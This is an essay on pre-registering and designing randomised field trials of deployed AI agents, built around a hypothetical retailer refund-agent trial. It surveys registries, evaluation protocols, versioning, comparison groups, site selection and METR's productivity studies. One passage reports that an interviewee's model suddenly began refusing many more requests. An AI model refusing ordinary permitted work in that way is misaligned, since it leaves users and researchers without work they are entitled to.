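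AsPredicted deliberately lets researchers keep a pre-registration private forever. A form stays private until an author publishes it, and nobody can modify it after that, according to ZBW's *Three in One for Open Science* (2025). A blog post, *The paper is the preregistration of the replication*, quotes AsPredicted's reasoning that compulsory publication would discourage researchers from pre-registering. The post questions this reasoning with an example in which a researcher with one survey privately registers three papers, each with five hypotheses, and then writes up only the paper with the most impressive results. Readers can see whether that paper omits any of its five hypotheses, but they never learn about the other ten.

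AsPredicted's reasoning is sensible for academics who are free not to register, but it doesn't suit a developer testing its own product, because a private form doesn't protect readers if the developer withholds a bad result. A developer could also file one form that names speed as the primary outcome and another that names accuracy, then publish whichever fits the results. AsPredicted is acceptable for such a study only if the team publishes the form on the day of filing.

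### Two entries, field by field

Two entries in the AEA registry show how much a careful reader can learn from the public fields. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026; AEARCTR-0017902) compares agents that draw on local knowledge, a centrally developed agent, and Microsoft's standard Copilot in a large enterprise. In *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025; AEARCTR-0017259), an AI agent telephones a technology company's customers to arrange appointments, and half the customers hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI is calling.

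The table describes the versions dated 19 February 2026 and 26 November 2025. Either team may have added to its entry since then, and the history tab would show any additions. The last column is a model entry for the invented refund trial.

| Field | Bojinov | Grabe and Lübke | Refund trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | One day before the start | Two days after the start | Before the first case |
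| Primary outcome | "Quality of task output" | Appointment booked or not | Percentage of decisions marked right, 20 cases per worker, four weeks |
| Unit of randomisation | Individual participant | Call, customer or day | Worker; 200 clusters, 4,000 cases |
| Minimum detectable effect | Blank | Blank | In percentage points, with the assumptions behind it |
| Analysis plan | Attached, closed to the public | None shown | Attached, opens on a stated date |

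Bojinov registered on time, and the entry is fairly informative. About 2,000 of 7,000 employees are expected to volunteer, and the company will assign each volunteer to one of four groups with equal probability. The volunteers then complete experimental tasks, so the study is closer to a laboratory experiment with real staff than to a field study. The entry itself uses the term "lab experiment".

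The entry's weak point is its primary outcome, "Quality of task output", which is about as specific as "Quality of Life", an example ClinicalTrials.gov gives of what not to write. For how the team will construct the measure, the entry refers readers to a closed plan, which may well define it precisely, name the graders and fix the main comparison. Until the plan is public, readers can't tell whether a later paper used the measure the team first intended. The four groups also allow six pairwise comparisons, and the public fields don't indicate which one matters most. The intervention field is blank, and the abstract names only three approaches for the four groups.

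The entry could easily have included the minimum detectable effect. If 2,000 people take part and each receives one quality score, each group will have about 500 people. A comparison of two groups would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations at the 5% level. If the entry had included that figure, a reader who later saw a null result would know how large an effect the study could have missed.

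Grabe and Lübke have the better primary outcome, because it is simply whether the agent booked an appointment, and nobody has to judge quality. They registered on Tuesday, 25 November 2025, two days after the stated start date, a Sunday. That delay is probably too short to matter. They may not have seen any results by then, but readers can't confirm that from the entry. Under the AEA registry's rules, the trial does not qualify for the orange clock icon that marks pre-registered trials, though it would have counted as pre-registered under Brodeur and colleagues' looser definition.

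A bigger problem is that the entry is inconsistent about the unit of randomisation. The abstract describes random assignment of calls, while the method field describes the firm flipping a digital coin for each customer. According to the unit field, all customers due for a call on a given day go into the same group. That is clustered assignment, yet the entry answers "No" to whether the treatment was clustered.

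These descriptions imply very different amounts of evidence. If the firm flips a coin for each customer, the trial has 8,000 independent assignments. If it flips one for each day, the trial has at most 26, because the intervention runs from 23 November to 18 December. Customers called on the same day may resemble each other, for instance because a service failure that morning annoyed them all. Suppose the correlation between two customers on the same day is only 0.01. With about 308 calls a day, the variance of the estimate is then about four times (1 + 307 × 0.01) what it would be with independent customers, so the 8,000 customers would provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. An analyst who ignored this would report a standard error half as large as it should be, and could easily find an effect that isn't there.

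Other parts of the entry also leave room for choice. The abstract emphasises whether customers stay on the line, but the outcome field lists bookings. Customer sentiment is in the design description but not among the outcomes. Grabe and Lübke may have settled all this in a plan they have not posted. The registry's reviewers are supposed to check for consistency, but they published the entry the day after submission, so publication there isn't a sign that the details agree.

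### Two proposals for AI studies

General registries have no fields designed for AI. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems that includes pre-registration. It has six phases: goals and objectives, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, data analysis, and conclusions and review. Evaluators pre-register at the end of the third phase and complete the registration at the end of the sixth with a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

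The first phase is the most useful addition for an operator. The team has to separate the purpose of the project from its technical objective and set criteria for success. The retailer's purpose is to decide whether to keep the refund agent, and its technical objective is to estimate the share of the agent's decisions that are right. If the retailer commits beforehand to keeping the agent only if accuracy stays above 70%, for example, it can't later accept 66% because the agent was fast.

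Carro and colleagues also want others to comment on the plan before the evaluation starts. They argue that this discourages teams from registering a study they have already finished, since a reviewer may ask for changes they could no longer make. That works only if the reviewer can require those changes, as an auditor or a regulator might.

The protocol is too permissive in two ways for a developer studying its own agent. It allows the pre-registration to be private, and in the fifth phase it allows evaluators to explore the data and adjust the analysis plan before they run the planned analysis. They must document the change, but by then they have seen the data. In a field study, evaluators should run the registered analysis unaltered before they explore the data.

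Carro and colleagues say the protocol is designed for studies that evaluate the AI system itself. They consider it less suitable for measuring how a system affects people's performance, which may require methods from psychology and the social sciences. The protocol does not yet have its own registry.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give people access to AI and measure the effect on them. The fourth is that researchers should register the trial in advance, publish the full protocol and analysis plan with a version history, and record deviations as they happen. The eighteenth is that they should register all their criteria for judging quality before collecting data and apply the same criteria to work done with and without AI. If they have to change a measure midway, they should report results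 under both the old and new versions. That would be a good rule for the refund trial, where the retailer might be tempted to change what counts as a right decision after seeing what the agent does well.

The framework also defines levels of transparency. At the first level, researchers disclose what they did, and at the second, they share their plans and data. At the third, an independent party confirms that the registration is complete and was time-stamped before data collection. The fourth covers repeating the analysis or the study. Neither AEA entry shows evidence of a third-level check, and few company studies are likely to have had one.

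One of its stricter requirements is a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI's causal effects. Keeping the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect then takes about 70% more participants. An operator with 200 support workers can't hire 140 more for a trial, so it should decide on the threshold before registering, while it can still lengthen the trial or accept a larger minimum detectable effect.

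The registration guideline calls for a public protocol without addressing trade secrets or mentioning embargoes, so some developers may ignore it. One of the four registries it lists, AsPredicted, uses a fixed form that cannot hold a version history. The wider framework does not cover trials without random assignment, its registration templates have yet to be developed, and nobody has tested whether following it improves studies. Its authors also expect that as AI systems become more autonomous, people and AI will interact in ways the guidelines may not anticipate.

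The *Principles* and PREP-Eval each fit part of a study of a deployed agent. The refund trial assigns workers at random, as in the *Principles*, but it also evaluates the system, as in PREP-Eval, because the agent makes many of the decisions that graders mark. Vaccaro's registration template for AI agents is for simulated experiments. Until someone combines these approaches, the retailer could describe the trial in the AEA registry's fields and attach a document covering PREP-Eval's first three phases, with the agent's instructions under embargo.

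## Describing the agent and what it is compared with

A registration has to describe the agent in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether anyone changed it, and the comparison group's working conditions just as fully. Two retailers could both report that an agent raised the share of correct refund decisions by six percentage points, yet have tested different things. One agent might pay refunds of any size by itself, while the other prepares each payment for a worker to approve. One retailer might have compared its agent with workers who had no AI, and the other with workers who had last year's agent.

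### What makes up the treatment

A model's name is not enough to identify an agent. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), a paper about AI systems that analyse data, defines a version as one fixed configuration of the model, its settings, its instructions and its tools. This definition suits other agents too. Editing an instruction creates a new version, and so does a provider's update to a hosted model, even if the model's name stays the same. An agent that remembers earlier cases therefore becomes a new version after every case. The retailer can't register thousands of versions, but it can state what the agent stores and whether its memory is empty when the trial starts.

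| Component | What to fix in the plan | What to log during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated identifier and settings | Identifier used for each case |
| Instructions | Full text, under embargo if secret | Every edit and its time |
| Tools and permissions | Which systems the agent can read or change | Every action |
| Payments | Largest refund it can make alone | Requests above the limit |
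| Computing budget | Maximum time and cost per case | Actual cost per case |
| Retries | Number of attempts, and what follows the last | Failed attempts |
| Supervisor's powers | Approving, reversing, taking over, switching off | Each use of these powers |
| Training | Hours, content and trainer | Attendance |

Vaccaro points out that a larger computing budget, in the form of extra text, turns or tool calls, can change an agent's strategy as well as its average performance. A developer could run the trial agent on a much larger budget than paying customers get. Logging the cost per case would reveal this, and CGD proposes that a central research tracker record such costs along with the models used.

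The supervisor's powers determine what the trial measures. If workers correct the agent's mistakes before the retailer pays out any money, graders are marking the joint work of agent and worker. That may be what the retailer wants to know, but another firm couldn't use the result to predict how the agent would perform unsupervised.

Training matters because people get better at using AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance. One, from an AI company, expected complete novices to gain little but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. A trial that starts on the workers' first day with the agent may therefore understate its later value. The plan should say whether cases from the first few days count.

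Medical researchers already have standards for some of this. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for reporting trials of medical AI, covers the algorithm's version and the policy on updates, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Its companion for trial protocols, SPIRIT-AI, requires researchers to plan how they will handle updates before the trial begins. Both assume a medical setting and a treatment that mostly stays the same.

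### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro's registration template, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, has the most complete list of what to specify in advance about the model itself. Researchers give the model's dated identifier ("gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4") and the date of access, because providers may change a model without renaming it. They also give the settings that control randomness, the limits on length, time and retries, and the exact text of every prompt. They state how they will treat refusals and garbled answers, and confirm that they have not begun collecting data.

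The template allows designs that depend on pilot results if researchers write the rules first. For example, they can commit to using harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right in the pilot.

Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and which models they tried in pilots, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Such choices can change the results, as Vaccaro's anchoring simulation shows. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 versions of the experiment. For each, she calculated an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it pulls estimates towards itself. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, a reversed effect, to above 1.

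A researcher could even pick three models from different families whose results happen to agree and present that agreement as a robustness check. Vaccaro uses the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models exhibit anchoring.

### The one-dollar objection

The best-known objection to registering such experiments is that they are too cheap. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argued that pre-registration was "not likely to work for AI experiments" because registries rely on each experiment having a fixed cost and have little benefit when a run takes "$1 and 30 seconds". Horton preferred a norm of publishing experiments that anybody can easily rerun. In the paper's February 2026 revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning acknowledge that prompts make p-hacking easy, and recommend showing results under many variations of the prompt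 and making all the code public.

Vaccaro replies that the low cost of these experiments makes registration more necessary, because researchers can search through configurations without anyone noticing. She compares the experiments to meta-analyses, which researchers now routinely register even though they are also cheap to redo. She adds that others can use public code to repeat the version a researcher kept, but not to learn about the ones the researcher discarded.

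She is right about the need, but Horton is still partly right. If an experiment takes 30 seconds, a researcher can run it first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro concedes that the attestation and the pilot history both depend on the researcher's honesty.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers register an experiment now and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they can't have tried already. To test the idea, they ran 11 configurations on 20 models in two tasks with no real effect to find. One task was to judge which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect failed to appear on the next in 73.9% of cases in one task and 72.7% in the other. They also registered the procedure and then ran it on a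 newly released model, where six of seven false effects disappeared.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted an effect as present if a model picked the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, a threshold they set low to catch small shifts. A model guessing at random would meet it about 31% of the time, so a false effect would disappear on the next model in about 69% of cases by chance. Still, a fresh test should catch lucky results that don't repeat. A bigger problem for agent studies is that developers can try their own models before release, so the method does not restrain them even though they have the most to gain.

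Horton's objection concerns experiments that cost about a dollar, so it has little force against a field trial that takes 200 people four weeks. It does apply to the replays of old cases that come before the trial. Horton's alternative can't be used for a field trial, because nobody can repeat last month's interactions with customers.

### What carries over to a deployment

Most of Vaccaro's template applies to deployments, including the exact identifiers, prompts, budgets, retry rules and advance rules for staged designs. The same details matter for any model that does the grading. Her advice to test and report a range of configurations mostly doesn't apply, because the retailer cannot test 2,430 agents on live customers. Her list of researchers' choices covers tools, memory and the number of agents, but a deployment also needs entries for the human supervisor, staff training and permission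 to spend real money.

Pilot history also belongs in the pre-registration of a field study, though it means something different there than in a simulation. If a researcher running a simulation adjusts a prompt until a model shows a bias, a later test meant to confirm the bias on the same model will probably show it again. The retailer can improve its agent by trying 40 sets of instructions on last year's requests without biasing the trial, because the trial uses new requests and random assignment.

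Readers should know how much work went into tuning the agent, because another retailer that installs it without any tuning may gain less. CGD suspects that the quality of the team delivering an AI intervention may matter more than which intervention it delivers.

Live pilots need stricter disclosure than replays. Suppose the agent makes no difference, and the retailer runs up to four small live trials, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, instead of the 5% for a single trial. If the retailer registered only the successful trial, readers would not see this higher risk, so the entry should list every earlier live pilot and its result.

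### When the model changes during the study

Most long trials will have to deal with a new model. CGD found that AI trials were planned to last 11.3 months on average, which is more than three model generations. A generation here is the average time between the leading labs' announcements of flagship models, which is less than four months. CGD counted from planned start to planned end, so participants may use the AI for only part of that time. But even a four-week trial would have roughly a one-in-four chance of coinciding with a release if releases came at regular intervals.

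Smaller changes can happen without notice. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was planning a study when "the same exact model" began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier snapshot. Paskov and colleagues drew nine challenges from their interviews and rated only this one as native to language models, with little or no precedent in other trials.

A team has three ways to handle updates, and each leads to a different conclusion.

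| Choice | What the result describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | The effect of one configuration | May be out of date when published |
| Register a rule for updates | The effect of an agent that the operator updates in a stated way | Hard to credit any one version |
| Give access to whatever is current | The effect of having the product between two dates | The developer can change the treatment at will |

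Freezing the agent's version is best for a short trial. The developer should promise in writing to keep the dated version available, and the team can check that it hasn't changed by running the same requests through the agent every night. Answers vary a little even when the version stays the same, so the team needs to measure the normal variation before the trial starts. Freezing also limits the conclusion to that version. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which reports a four-week trial of a science tutor for English secondary schools, states that its result concerns one configuration at one point in the product's development. It calls for "version-aware" evidence that researchers update through replication.

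A rule for updates makes more sense in a trial that lasts a year. The rule's criteria should be precise enough for a third party to decide whether any new release qualifies, as Thomas and colleagues advise for choosing a future model. The retailer might commit to adopting the developer's next general-purpose model within two days, provided it costs no more per case and gets at least as many of 500 old requests right.

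If the agent moves to a new model during the trial, everyone using it should switch on the same day. Paskov and colleagues note that a uniform change can leave the comparison between groups valid, although the trial then measures exposure to a changing system. If some workers get the new model earlier because of where they work, for example, differences between versions become hard to separate from differences between workplaces.

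Even a uniform switch won't show how much better the new model is, because the agent's effect may also grow as the workers get more practice. To isolate the new model's effect, the retailer would have to switch 50 of its 100 agent workers, chosen at random, and leave the other 50 on the old model.

Testing whichever version of the agent is current comes closest to what many operators buy, since a subscription usually includes updates. It is also the riskiest choice when the developer has a stake in the result. A developer that sees disappointing figures in the second week can fix the agent in the third, giving the trial more attention than ordinary customers will get. The plan should therefore keep outcome data from anyone who can change the agent until the trial ends. The team should log the versions in any case, so that readers can tell which ones the workers used.

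CGD also recommends designs whose results will still apply when the model changes. Among other things, it suggests adding a third group that receives a cheaper version of the intervention that would be feasible at scale. If the refund agent worked about as well on a cheap model as on the best one, the retailer would have some reason to expect the result to hold after an update. But splitting 200 workers into three groups leaves about 67 in each, which makes the standard error of each comparison about 22% larger than with two groups.

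### What the comparison group gets

An agent's measured gain depends as much on the comparison as on the agent. Suppose workers get 66% of refund decisions right with every AI feature switched off, 70% with their usual tools, 75% with last year's agent and 76% with the new agent. The new agent's gain is then ten percentage points over no AI, six over the usual tools or one over last year's agent. All three figures are correct, and a vendor would naturally prefer to advertise the largest.

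An operator without an agent needs to compare the agent with workers' usual tools, which the agent would replace. An operator that already has an agent needs to compare the new version with the older one. Comparing the agent with no AI at all helps estimate what AI contributes overall, but few operators are choosing between those two options, and some workers may refuse to take part if they can't use AI.

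"No AI" is also hard to define. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limited the comparison group to internet search or other non-AI tools, while others provided human experts or alternative software. One expert pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before they had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The experts recommended describing the technology or way of working that the AI replaces. For the refund trial, that means listing the usual tools and their versions, since the help-desk software could gain AI features during the trial.

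The groups should differ only in what the study claims to test. The *Principles* recommend giving both groups identical interfaces, with the AI features disabled for the comparison group. If the refund agent comes with a new screen that shows a customer's order history, the screen alone might improve decisions. A retailer deciding whether to buy the agent and screen together can test them together, but it should register both as the treatment and not attribute any gain to the agent alone. Likewise, if the training for workers who will use the agent includes a refresher on refund policy, the comparison workers should get the refresher too.

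### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

Workers without the agent can open a chatbot on their phones. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who aren't given the drug probably can't get it. CGD worries that many trials will end up comparing AI that researchers provide with AI that people have quietly adopted on their own.

The *Principles* recommend that the main analysis be intention-to-treat, which keeps every worker in their assigned group regardless of what they did. Suppose the agent raises accuracy by ten points for workers who use it, but 10% of the agent group switch it off, and 20% of the comparison group use a chatbot that helps just as much. The measured difference is 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7 points. That is a fair estimate of what the retailer gained by providing the agent under those conditions, but it understates how much the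 agent helps someone who would otherwise have no AI.

Dividing the 7 points by 0.7, the difference in the share of workers using AI, recovers the 10 points. The *Principles* recommend this adjustment only as a secondary check, and it can easily mislead in agent studies. If the chatbot is only half as helpful as the agent, the measured difference is 8 points, and the same division gives 11.4. A chatbot that advises and an agent that pays refunds are unlikely to be equally helpful, so the registration should define what counts as using AI.

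The experts in Paskov and colleagues' paper suggest monitoring the comparison group for AI use, blocking websites, and offering an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty. These are good ways to measure or limit the problem. Some experts would also remove the rule-breakers from the data, but this is riskier. Workers who turn to a chatbot may be the keenest or the ones who are struggling, and removing them from only one group undoes the balance that random assignment created. Blocking chatbots also makes the comparison artificial if staff already use them with the firm's approval, because they are then among the usual tools.

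Groups can also affect each other even when everyone follows the rules. Workers in the agent group may pass on what they learn to colleagues in the comparison group, which Paskov and colleagues call a spillover. Less obviously, if both groups draw requests from one queue and the agent quickly takes the simple ones, the comparison workers are left with the hard ones and their accuracy falls, which makes the agent look better than it is. Routing requests to workers at random prevents this.

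Paskov and colleagues' interviews are a good guide to what can go wrong, but they don't show how often those problems occur in deployments. Of the 53 experts approached, 16 took part, and only one of those worked at an AI company. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants and mostly concerned people using AI for set tasks, often in biology.

### The wording for the refund trial

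The *Principles* give a template for reporting a causal claim, which names the population, the AI condition, the comparison and the study period along with the estimated effect. The retailer can register everything except the effect beforehand. Its entry might read as follows, with the agent's instructions in an embargoed attachment:

> Two hundred support workers are randomly assigned to two groups of 100. For the four weeks after launch, one group supervises a refund agent and the other settles refunds with the retailer's usual tools. Requests are routed at random to workers in both groups. The agent runs on the dated model version in Attachment A, with the instructions, settings and tools listed there, and keeps no memory between requests. It can read orders and messages and pay refunds of up to $100, but workers must approve larger ones. It may spend up to $0.50 on computing per request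 and make two attempts, after which the worker decides. Workers can take over any request before payment and can switch the agent off. Graders mark the final decision, whoever made it. Before launch, all workers receive two hours of training on refund policy, and agent workers receive two more on supervising the agent. Requests count from the first day. Attachment B lists the usual tools and their versions. Company policy already forbids public chatbots, and the retailer will block them on work computers. After the trial, it will ask all workers whether they used one for refund decisions, with no penalty for saying yes. The main analysis keeps every worker in the assigned group. The retailer will not change the agent during the four weeks unless the developer withdraws the model or somebody finds a security fault. If either happens, all agent workers will move on the same day to the replacement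 named in Attachment A, and the main result will still cover all four weeks. Nobody who can change the agent will see outcome data before the trial ends. Before registering, the team tried 40 sets of instructions and three models on 5,000 of last year's requests, and ran one live pilot with ten workers for one week. Attachment C gives the results, and none of those ten workers is in the trial.

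## Choosing sites, participants and sample size

A study with a well-described agent and a fair comparison can still mislead if it takes place at an unusual firm, if participants behave differently because researchers are watching, or if it is too small. The first two problems are familiar from development economics, where governments and charities often want to copy a programme that worked elsewhere. Critics there have long written about the weaknesses of field experiments, and most of their criticisms point to something a registration should state.

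### Sites that volunteer

The clearest evidence about site selection comes from an electricity-saving programme in which Opower, a US company, worked with utilities to send households reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analysed 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households.

The first ten trials were successful and spread across the country. Allcott used their data on 508,000 households to predict the average effect in the next 101 trials, adjusting for measured differences between the households. The reports cut electricity use by 1.26% at the later sites, but two methods of prediction overstated the saving, one by 0.41 percentage points (about a third) and the other by 0.66 (about half).

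An organisation may be more willing to join a trial if it already knows that its programme works. At Opower, early sites showed larger effects mostly for less strategic reasons. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more to the reports. Utilities also tended to start with heavy electricity users, who had more to cut, and add other households later. Allcott notes that early sites could show smaller effects in other programmes, since an innovative organisation may already have so many good schemes that one more adds little.

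Operators will probably adopt agents in a similar order. The first to volunteer are likely to have tidy records, keen managers and engineers to spare. They may also give the agent the easiest work first, as Alibaba did when it limited its agent to standardised requests. If the retailer's agent handles simple refunds first and disputed ones later, the first trial will overstate its eventual benefit. No single agent has been tested in 111 trials, so the size of this bias is unknown.

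Two large surgical trials in the 1990s show the risk of testing only at selected sites. They tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well and its use nearly doubled, but Allcott cites later research showing that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Some patients at those hospitals might have been better off with drugs.

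A registration should explain how the team found its site, how many operators it approached, and how many refused and why. It should also name the population the result is meant to apply to and compare the site with it on a few relevant features, such as accuracy before the agent was deployed and the share of requests that are routine. A developer can do better by inviting a random sample from its customer list and reporting how those that accepted differ from those that declined.

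Allcott still sees value in trials, because for the electricity reports a randomised trial at another site was a better guide than a non-randomised estimate from the same site. If that is also true of agents, a retailer should trust another retailer's trial over its own before–after comparison. It may not be, because the weather affects refund decisions less than it affects electricity use, but before–after comparisons have plenty of other problems.

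### Carrying a result to another setting

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, think it is unhelpful to demand that a trial's result hold elsewhere (external validity). In their view, people who demand this expect too much of a trial and undervalue what it can contribute. Trials need few assumptions, so they are good for persuading a distrustful audience. But to predict what will happen in a new place, researchers have to combine trials with theory and other methods and find out "why things work".

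For the refund trial, this means registering why the agent should help. Perhaps it checks the order history every time, while busy workers often skip it. The agent should then help most in cases where the history matters, and the team can register that prediction and count those cases in both groups. Another retailer can check whether its own workers make the same mistake. If they already check the history and mostly go wrong because the refund policy is ambiguous, the agent will probably help them less.

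Many experimenters prefer the simpler answer of running more trials in more places. The economists Angrist and Pischke argued for this in 2010, in a passage that Allcott quotes. It is a good answer if the places vary enough, but ten sites in the Opower trials volunteered for similar reasons, and their results were misleading in much the same way.

Results can also depend on who runs the programme. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) studied a scheme to hire extra teachers on fixed-term contracts. An international charity ran the scheme in some randomly chosen schools, and the Kenyan government ran it in others. Test scores rose significantly under the charity and not at all under the government, although the contracts were identical. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap, which Bold and colleagues attribute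 mainly to bureaucratic and political opposition that delayed the scheme and changed how people interpreted the contracts.

The nearest equivalent in an agent study is a developer that sends its own engineers to install the agent and fix it every evening. A registration should state who sets up and supports the agent, for how many hours, and whether an ordinary customer would get the same service. Experimenters can fairly point out that Bold and colleagues needed an experiment to discover this problem. The retailer could copy their design by having the developer's engineers support half the workers who use the agent and the normal help desk support the other half, though each group would have only 50 workers.

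The Kenyan result is especially relevant to public agencies. CGD reports that 10.7% of AI-related trials in the American Economic Association's registry involve government, compared with 14.1% of all trials.

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, examined hundreds of evaluations of development programmes and found that the effects of similar programmes varied widely. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after adjusting for sample size. Accounting for such characteristics made the results noticeably easier to predict, but reviewers can do this only if each study records them. Studies of agents should record who ran the study, how experienced the workers were, how difficult the work was and how well people did it before the agent was introduced.

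A single trial of an AI system leaves readers with the same difficulty. In Sierra Leone, more than 1,700 secondary students took part in an eight-week classroom trial of an AI tutor, which raised mathematics results by 0.26 standard deviations, according to CGD. The tutor advises students and doesn't act for them, so it isn't strictly an agent. But a school deciding whether to copy the scheme is in much the same position as a retailer reading about another retailer's agent.

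The school can't tell how much the gain depended on the teachers, on what the students had before, or on the involvement of Google DeepMind, an AI developer and partner in the trial. CGD adds that the cost is unclear. A new trial elsewhere could test the teacher's role by randomly assigning classes to teacher-led or independent use and registering that comparison as the main one.

Even within one firm, a result may not hold when more people use the agent. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but output didn't rise to match because reviewers took longer over the extra code and asked for more revisions. The firms chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But a trial that gives the agent to a few people in each firm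 could easily miss such a bottleneck. If the refund agent refers suspicious requests to a small fraud team, that team may cope when 100 workers have the agent but fall behind when all 200 do. Researchers should register what share of the staff will use the agent and which teams handle work from staff both with and without it.

### Working under observation

People may work harder when they know researchers are watching. Economists call this a Hawthorne effect, after an American factory where researchers reported it about a century ago. In *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, Leonard and Masatu (2006) interviewed patients in Tanzania who had seen a doctor before or after a research team arrived. Reported quality of care rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived, then fell back to about its old level by the 10th to 15th patient. But in *Was There Really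 a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2011) recovered the factory's original data and found at most subtle signs of the effect.

Observation does little harm to the comparison if it changes both groups equally, but in a trial of an agent the groups may well react differently. Workers without the agent might work harder than usual because they fear they will lose their jobs if the agent does well. Those with the agent may be enthusiastic about it or hope that it fails.

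Researchers can't hide the treatment, because participants can see whether they are using AI. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues therefore expect results to reflect participants' beliefs about AI as well as its abilities. A retailer that wants to know what happens when its staff get the agent can reasonably count their enthusiasm as part of the effect, as long as the trial lasts long enough for the novelty to fade, but a developer that wants to isolate the model's contribution can't count it.

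The registration should state what both groups will hear about the study and about their jobs. The retailer can reduce the effect of being observed by drawing the graded cases from its ordinary records, without telling workers which cases it will pick. It should also grade some cases from the month before launch. If the comparison group's accuracy jumps when the trial begins, the workers are probably reacting to the trial.

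### When participants refuse to work without AI

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has run into a selection problem that development economists rarely face. For the first of its two trials, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each one. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

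Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings. Becker and colleagues said the result doesn't show that AI is unhelpful in other settings. Their participants knew their code unusually well, and their projects averaged 1.1 million lines with strict standards for contributions.

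METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. The trial had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how it went wrong. The table gives the change in completion time when AI was allowed, so a negative number means AI saved time.

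| Trial and group | Programmers | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a saving of about a third among the returning programmers and a saving of about 16% among the new ones. A real saving of 10% would probably not have reached significance in either group.

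The larger problem was who took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some participants ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long each task took.

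METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the estimates show, because the missing tasks are the ones where it helps most. This is plausible, but it relies on programmers knowing which tasks those are, and their forecasts in the first trial were wrong by more than 40 percentage points. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives the forecasts some support. It estimates a 12% saving on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks before settling on one that showed a large difference, and gives no measure of uncertainty, so the finding is exploratory.

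The two trials also show how little one study reveals about variation between settings. Because a single trial can't measure that variation, the blog post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that the effects of AI vary between studies as much as effects in medicine and economics do. Under that assumption, a repeat of the first trial could plausibly find that tasks take anywhere from less than half as long with AI to almost three times as long.

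A registration can't make people work without AI, but it should commit the team to reporting how many people it invited, how many declined and why, and what it paid participants. If participants choose their own tasks, they should list every task they plan to do during the study period, including those they won't submit to the study. Task selection is less of a problem for the retailer, because workers can't hold back tedious requests when customers create them and the system routes them at random.

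The team should also specify in advance which tasks the result covers. METR (2026) distinguishes the tasks people would do without AI from those they choose once they have it. A programmer with an agent might build a dashboard that would never have been worth a day's work by hand. Counting the dashboard as a day saved exaggerates the benefit.

METR has since tried two other approaches. One was a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on which of three measures was used. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey also has a selection problem. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

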